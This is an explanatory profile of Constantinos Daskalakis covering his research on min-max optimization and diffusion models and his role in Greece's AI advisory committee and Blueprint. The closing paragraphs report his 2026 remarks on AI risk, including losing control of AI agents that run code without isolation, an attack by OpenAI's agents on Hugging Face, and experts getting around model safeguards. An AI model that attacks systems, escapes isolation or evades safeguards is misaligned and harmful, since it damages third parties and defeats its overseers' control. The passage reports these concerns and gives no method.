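After 20 steps the distances are about 9.3 and 0.015. The 2017 paper proves that the optimistic method converges for all *bilinear* functions, which are linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. Earlier guarantees covered only the average of all the steps, which is little help with neural networks because averaging their parameters may not produce a good network. In experiments, the optimistic method learned the distribution of a set of DNA sequences more accurately than variants of gradient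 descent. A version of it also improved a standard score for generated images.

Neural networks are not bilinear, and in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) showed that the general problem is hard even for an approximate *local* equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. Such a point always exists for short enough distances, but finding one is PPAD-complete, just like finding a Nash equilibrium. They also proved, without any assumption about PPAD, that a method that only evaluates f and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

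Finding a local minimum is much easier because progress can be measured by how far f falls. If f stays between 0 and 1 and every step lowers it by at least 0.001, the search ends within 1,000 steps. When one player tries to lower f and the other tries to raise it, f can rise and fall forever.

The 2020 proof applied only to problems with *joint* constraints, where the values one player may choose depend on the other's choice. Two competing networks normally choose their parameters independently, so the theorem did not cover them. The proof used functions of the form F(x)·(x − y), where F encodes a hard fixed-point problem, and the constraints kept x close to y. Without these constraints, an extra term in x's gradient can create equilibria that are easy to find but unrelated to the hard problem.

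The gap remained until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses numbers between 0 and 1. In their construction, any equilibrium solves one of two hard problems, either a puzzle about a circuit or, if x and y end up close where they should be far apart, a second problem built into the function. In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) extended the exponential bound on evaluations to independent choices in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*.

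On his research page, MIT CSAIL's *Complete Publications*, Daskalakis concludes from the 2020 theorem that choosing complex models for several agents and training them by competing gradient descent, or any other procedure, "is just not going to work", even with two agents. The theorem did not justify this for independent choices, but the 2026 results do. The claim is still too strong, because these theorems, like the one on Nash equilibria, concern only the worst case. Many people, including Daskalakis and his coauthors, have trained useful GANs.

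Some of his results also show ways around the obstacle. One way is to use the structure of a particular problem. With Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich, he proved that two directly competing agents, each using its own gradient method, can reach an equilibrium in games that unfold over many rounds. Another way is to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator privately recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by deviating from the recommendation. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. Linear programming finds such equilibria quickly when each player has a short list of moves, but not when there are too many possible strategies to list, as in poker or in routing traffic through a network.

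*Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024), which Daskalakis wrote with four colleagues, gave the first efficient algorithms for a weaker version of correlated equilibrium in such games. This version rules out only gains from departures that are a linear function of the recommended strategy.

His 2026 work suggests that some weakening of this kind is necessary. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where each player picks a point from a region with flat faces. A correlated equilibrium is therefore as hard to find in these games as a Nash equilibrium, although game theorists had generally assumed it was easier.

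The researchers illustrated the idea with a simpler game, in which one player chooses a point x and the other a point y. The first player tries to match y, while the second tries to match f(x), where f is a function whose fixed points are hard to find. A Nash equilibrium has x = y = f(x), so it gives a fixed point. A correlated equilibrium gives only a set of points, each a weighted average of the values of f on the set. The researchers showed how to choose the game so that even such a set is enough to find an approximate fixed point.

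The hardness applies when the allowed error shrinks as the games grow. For a fixed error, polynomial-time algorithms exist, and Daskalakis helped find one. For games like poker, the complexity of computing a correlated equilibrium is still open.

Some fixed points are easy to find. A *contraction* is a function that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying it repeatedly leads to its only fixed point, but very slowly if the factor is close to 1. In July 2026, Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and Brian Hu Zhang gave a polynomial-time method for finding this point under some ways of measuring distance, in *Polynomial-time computation of $\ell_p$-contraction fixed points for even $p$*.

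### Learning from flawed data

Statistical methods usually assume that a sample is representative, but often part of the data is systematically missing. *Truncation* means that values outside some set never appear in the sample. If values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but we only see the positive ones, their average is about 0.80 instead of 0, and collecting more data does not correct this. Francis Galton ran into this problem in the 19th century with the speeds of American trotting horses.

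In *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018), Daskalakis and three colleagues solved the problem efficiently for normal distributions with many variables. Their algorithm recovers the original averages and correlations, provided that it can check whether any given point would have been visible and that a reasonable share of the data is visible. According to *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019), this was the first algorithm with proven guarantees on both running time and the amount of data. The 2019 paper covers the case where the set of visible points is unknown, which can be solved only if that set is not too complicated.

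His recent work on flawed data is about diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for generating images. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. It forms the overall composition at high noise levels and the fine detail at low ones.

Developers usually discard poor-quality images before training diffusion models. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), which Daskalakis coauthored, proposes keeping these images but using each one only at the noise levels where its flaws do not matter.

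A blurred photograph and a sharp one look alike under enough noise, so a model can still learn composition from the blurred one. To find how much noise is enough, the researchers trained a classifier to tell noisy clean images from noisy flawed ones, and used a flawed image only at noise levels where the classifier was close to guessing. At low noise, they instead relied on the fact that removing a little noise from a pixel requires only a small patch around it, so an image of the wrong subject is useful if its patches look right. Many images are therefore usable at high and low noise but not in between, which the researchers call the "donut paradox".

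The researchers measured quality by *FID*, a score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. In one test, they blurred 90% of a set of small images. At the strongest blur, training on all the images gave an FID of 45.32, training on only the unblurred 10% gave 8.79, and the new method gave 6.16. In another test, they trained a model to generate pictures of dogs using 10% of the available dog pictures. Adding pictures of cats improved its FID from 12.08 to 8.92.

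The gains on ordinary datasets were smaller. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the largest model's score improved from 2.73 to 2.53 measured against images it had not trained on, but only from 1.81 to 1.80 against its training images. For a model that generates images from text, the researchers used 10.7 million low-quality synthetic images only at high noise levels, and FID fell from 12.37 to 10.61. Finishing the training on only the best images, a common approach, gave a slightly better FID of 10.27 but less varied images.

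The method works best for flaws in fine detail. A little noise hides blur, but hiding a color shift, fog or a missing region takes much more, which leaves little useful information. The theory is also weaker than the experiments. The main theorem shows that noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the difference between two collections by at most D/(2σ), where D is the largest distance between any two images, so it guarantees no reduction unless σ exceeds D/2.

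Daskalakis and his coauthors have since extended the method. *DiffEM* (2025) alternates between reconstructing clean data from corrupted observations and retraining the model on the result. *Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to improve the dataset it was trained on. The model removes only part of the noise from the flawed images, and the next round of training treats the results as still somewhat noisy. This is meant to avoid the decline in quality that often occurs when models train on their own output. The process takes extra computing time, and too many rounds can make the model worse, so *Ambient Dataloops* recommends it only when data is scarcer than computing power.

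*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot can learn the overall plan from a clumsy demonstration at high noise, and grasping from a demonstration of the wrong task at low noise. On two real-world tasks, with a large mixed collection of robot data, the method did up to 33% better than simply mixing good and bad data. The paper also proves a stronger version of the theorem about noise, but only for a simplified model in which the differences are confined to fine detail.

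Text needs a different method because diffusion models for text usually hide words instead of adding random noise, and a single visible technical term can reveal what a document is about. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, 2026), which Daras worked on but Daskalakis did not, therefore uses related data only at low noise, when most words are visible. By then the visible words indicate which kind of text the model is completing, and the model can still learn grammar and spelling from the related data. The method also works for proteins, which are sequences of amino acids. With only 197 examples from one protein family, it nearly doubled the share of generated proteins that were new, able to fold and members of the family, compared with standard fine-tuning.

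## Archimedes and the prime minister's committee on AI

### The Archimedes research unit

Many Greek scientists, like Daskalakis, earn a first degree in Greece and then go abroad for graduate study and a career. The Archimedes research unit gives some of them a way to do research in Greece. Papadimitriou and Daskalakis proposed it to the "Greece 2021" Committee, which organized celebrations of the 200th anniversary of the Greek War of Independence. The unit opened in January 2022 at the Athena Research Center in Athens and works on AI, data science and algorithms.

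Archimedes received its founding money, a little over 21 million euros, from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the European Union set up to help its members recover from the COVID-19 pandemic. The figure appears in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a note on Greece based on a 2024 survey. The funding works out to less than 5 million euros a year over the four and a half years to the project's planned end. For comparison, Greece's new supercomputer, Daedalus, has a budget of 42 million euros.

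The project, funded with EU recovery money, was due to end on June 30, 2026, so Archimedes needed another source of income to continue at the same size. A fixed end date is awkward for a unit that trains researchers, because a doctorate takes several years and a student who starts late in the project may still be studying when the grant ends.

Daskalakis has kept his post at MIT throughout. *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (November 2024), by Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, lists him as chief scientist of Archimedes and Timos Sellis as its director. Their titles suggest that Sellis runs the unit and Daskalakis guides its research.

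Archimedes funds doctoral candidates and visiting researchers, runs training programs and builds links with universities abroad, according to the OECD. In 2024, together with two Greek computing societies and the Institute of Educational Policy, it announced a national AI competition for middle and high school students. The students solve problems in areas such as computer vision and language processing, and can go on to represent Greece at an international olympiad.

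Archimedes produces a substantial amount of research for a unit of its size. It had 23 papers at the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. This count is a rough measure of its output, since papers in this field often have authors at several institutions, and a visitor's home university may have contributed more to a paper than Archimedes did. The count is also weak evidence of how the unit has fared since the EU project ended, because researchers normally submit papers to NeurIPS in the spring.

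### The Advisory Committee

The Greek government announced the High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence on October 19, 2023, with Daskalakis as chair. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis wanted it to outline a national AI strategy. Its subcommittees began meeting weekly in late October, although the OECD dates the committee to November 2023.

The Blueprint lists eleven committee members. Five of them, including Daskalakis and Sellis, work in computer science or data science. The others include John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, Vasso Kindi, a philosopher of science, and Fereniki Panagopoulou, who teaches constitutional and data protection law. George Pagoulatos was Greece's ambassador to the OECD, and Andreas Stavropoulos is a partner in a venture capital firm. A committee made up only of engineers would probably have written less about ethics and democracy.

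The members divided into four subcommittees, on business, education and research, regulation, and the use of AI by the state. They interviewed more than 20 government officials and more than 30 startup founders and representatives of large companies, among others, and met more than 20 times with officials from other European countries. They also held two workshops with large Greek companies in industries from banking to shipping.

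Some of their evidence is thin. They surveyed 21 AI startups, some of which operate abroad and count as Greek only because of their founders. The companies rated seven factors that influence AI business, such as funding, computing power and government policy, for Greece and for other countries. Skilled workers got the highest rating in both, 2.5 for Greece and 3.7 internationally. The other six factors all scored below 2 for Greece. The general pattern is believable, but the sample is too small for the exact scores to mean much.

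Accenture Greece, part of a consulting firm that sells AI services, gave the committee technical and operational support. The committee's reading also included two Accenture studies of generative AI. A firm like Accenture stands to gain when a government spends more on AI, though this doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

### The Blueprint and its six projects

The committee published its report in November 2024. Daskalakis and his colleagues wrote that Greece is "a relative latecomer" to AI and cannot catch up by copying larger countries. They therefore looked for fields in which Greece has an unusual advantage or need, such as shipping, tourism, culture, energy and protection against natural disasters. They called the strategy, which deals largely with data, education and investment, a matter of "existential importance" for the country.

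Eight principles come before the proposals. Most, such as transparency and respect for human dignity, are common in documents of this kind. The principle of "human flourishing" is more specific, since it rules out using AI to replace human work "for the sole purpose of reducing costs." A government that took this seriously would have to give a reason other than savings whenever it automated a service.

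The first of the six flagship projects is about data. A few large companies build the most capable general models, but anyone with good data on a particular field can adapt those models to it. The committee wanted new government units to catalog the data that public bodies hold, decide what else is worth collecting, and set rules for access. Greece would also create *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and *safe harbors*, which protect them from liability for certain real-world tests. A company could then test a system for predicting wildfires, for instance, before every legal question about it was settled.

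The committee pointed out that exclusive data can give Greek companies an advantage, but it also recommended open data policies, and foreign companies can use open data just as easily. Greece would have to choose which datasets to share and which to keep for local projects.

The OECD described a planned management structure for the whole strategy. The Ministry of Digital Governance would coordinate the work, a committee of ministries would oversee it, and a national authority would supervise AI in line with the EU's AI Act. Greece also has a National Data Strategy with aims similar to those of the first project, but it dates from 2020, so it cannot be a result of the Blueprint.

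The second project is a new graduate school and research institute, the AI Center of Excellence. The committee was worried that many talented Greeks leave the country after their first degree. It proposed a center with a large endowment, its own legislation to protect its independence, and perhaps a well-known foreign university as a partner. The center would also train workers and advise the government.

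Archimedes already does part of this job, but the description of the new center does not mention it, even though Archimedes' chief scientist and director both sat on the committee. Archimedes and the new center could compete for the same researchers and donors. However, an endowment would solve the problem Archimedes faced in 2026, when its main grant was due to run out. The OECD listed the new center as a flagship project, without a start date or budget.

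It had none for the third project either, an online platform for AI education with courses by experts from universities and companies. The state would subsidize access for groups such as students, and the platform would also host competitions and training for workers. Authors would earn money according to how much people used their material. That rewards popular courses, which are not always the best, so the platform's quality would depend on the "rigorous vetting process" the committee also asked for. The Archimedes school competition resembles one part of this project, but it began in the year the Blueprint came out, and the OECD lists it as a separate initiative.

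The fourth project, which has the clearest result, aimed to bring researchers, investors and companies together. The committee advised the government to enter an EU competition to host an *AI Factory*, a center that gives startups and other companies computing power and expert help. It also suggested a single program to promote Greece's existing tax breaks and visas to AI researchers and large cloud computing companies.

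Greece won one of the seven AI Factories that the EU had approved at the time of the OECD's note. Its factory, Pharos, has a budget of 30 million euros and is meant to use the Daedalus supercomputer. It supports work on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability. The OECD calls Pharos a flagship project under the Blueprint, so the committee can claim some credit for it. But the OECD dates Pharos to 2024, and the Blueprint came out only in November of that year. The bid was probably well under way by then, so the published report is unlikely to have prompted it, although committee members may have given the same advice earlier.

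The committee hoped the fifth project, a shared collection of data on Greek language and culture, would correct a bias in AI models. Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, where English dominates. The committee found that ChatGPT and similar models performed much worse in Greek than in English, and that their answers reflected mostly foreign sources. Similar biases can affect medicine. A diagnostic tool trained on western European patients may be less accurate for patients from southeastern Europe.

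The committee proposed collecting good Greek material, settling the copyright questions, and licensing the data for training new models or adapting existing ones. The comparison between Greek and English describes the models of 2024, and later models may well have narrowed the gap. But a model can write perfect Greek and still know little about Greek law or history, so better fluency would not solve the second problem. The OECD reported that Greek research centers and the Ministry of Digital Governance were taking part in two European projects to improve open language models in Greek, LLMs4EU and LLM Bridge. It did not present either project as a result of the Blueprint.

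The last project is a global forum on AI ethics, which would hold an annual international meeting, offer courses, lectures and podcasts, and include an observatory to track how AI affects democracy around the world. The committee thought Greece was a natural host because of its philosophical tradition, especially Plato and Aristotle. That tradition gives people a reason to enjoy meeting there, but it does not explain why governments or AI companies would listen to the forum.

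According to the OECD, Greece planned an AI observatory to collect information on AI companies, research and training within the country and to measure progress on the national strategy. Because its purpose is different, it should not count as the global observatory in the Blueprint.

Pharos was therefore the only flagship project for which the OECD gave both a start date and a budget. But the OECD's survey took place in 2024, at the earliest stage of the work, and slow progress on a new graduate school would be unsurprising after a few months. A more lasting weakness is that the descriptions of the six projects include no costs or deadlines, which makes it hard to tell whether a project is late or the government has quietly dropped it.

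The rest of the Blueprint has more modest proposals for the state's own use of AI, in areas including hospitals, courts and tax collection. An appendix contains practical advice for officials, starting with a check that a project "truly needs AI".

### Leaving the chair, and public statements in 2026

By September 2026 Daskalakis no longer chaired the committee. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, called him its former chair, and TyposThes' *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης* (2026) also listed the post as one he had held. Neither introduction gives the date or reason for his departure, or names a successor. The committee's task was to outline a strategy, and the OECD named other bodies as advisers on carrying it out. His term may therefore have ended when the committee's work did, but this is only a guess.

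He has continued to give advice in public, urging Greece in June 2026 to move from digitization to AI, with research and "smart" services, as reported in iefimerida.gr's *Δασκαλάκης -ΜΙΤ* (2026). The Blueprint helps explain the difference. A digitized hospital stores a patient's age, blood pressure and medical history in searchable form. Newer AI systems can also use the doctor's notes and the scans, which older software could not interpret unless someone first reduced them to a few numbers. Daskalakis made his call for research about two weeks before the EU project that had paid for Archimedes was scheduled to end.

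In another talk that summer, covered by LiFO's *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης* (2026), he argued that AI can make workers much more productive but can also make people "more foolish" if they rely on it uncritically. In July, at a festival of mathematics and music in Chania, Crete, he described humanism as the compass for deciding how to use AI, according to news.makedonias.gr's *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης από τα Χανιά* (2026).

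In September he discussed the risks of AI with Alekos Lidorikis of the Athens-Macedonian News Agency, and Greek headlines disagreed about what he had said. *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ): Ο κίνδυνος να χάσει ο άνθρωπος τον έλεγχο* (Zachioti, 2026) had a headline calling the risk of losing control of AI real, not hypothetical. But TyposThes, which quoted him at length, had him saying that this risk is "still hypothetical", while the risk of unpredictable or unwanted behavior is "already real". The headline may reflect his later remark that the situation could become uncontrollable if AI agents can run code without strict isolation from the internet. He gave the example of a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He traced the unpredictability to the way developers train large neural networks, and doubted that anyone would ever be able to certify a language model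 as reliable. In his view, how much this matters depends on the use. An invented reference does little harm if the reader checks it, but instructions for a biological weapon could do a great deal, and experts can get around a model's safeguards, especially if the model is open. He also thought that a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would not be enough to prevent cyberattacks, as Ζαφειροπούλου reported, because powerful open models are already available. Their availability is a good reason to build better defenses, but a weaker argument against a slowdown, which could still delay more dangerous models.
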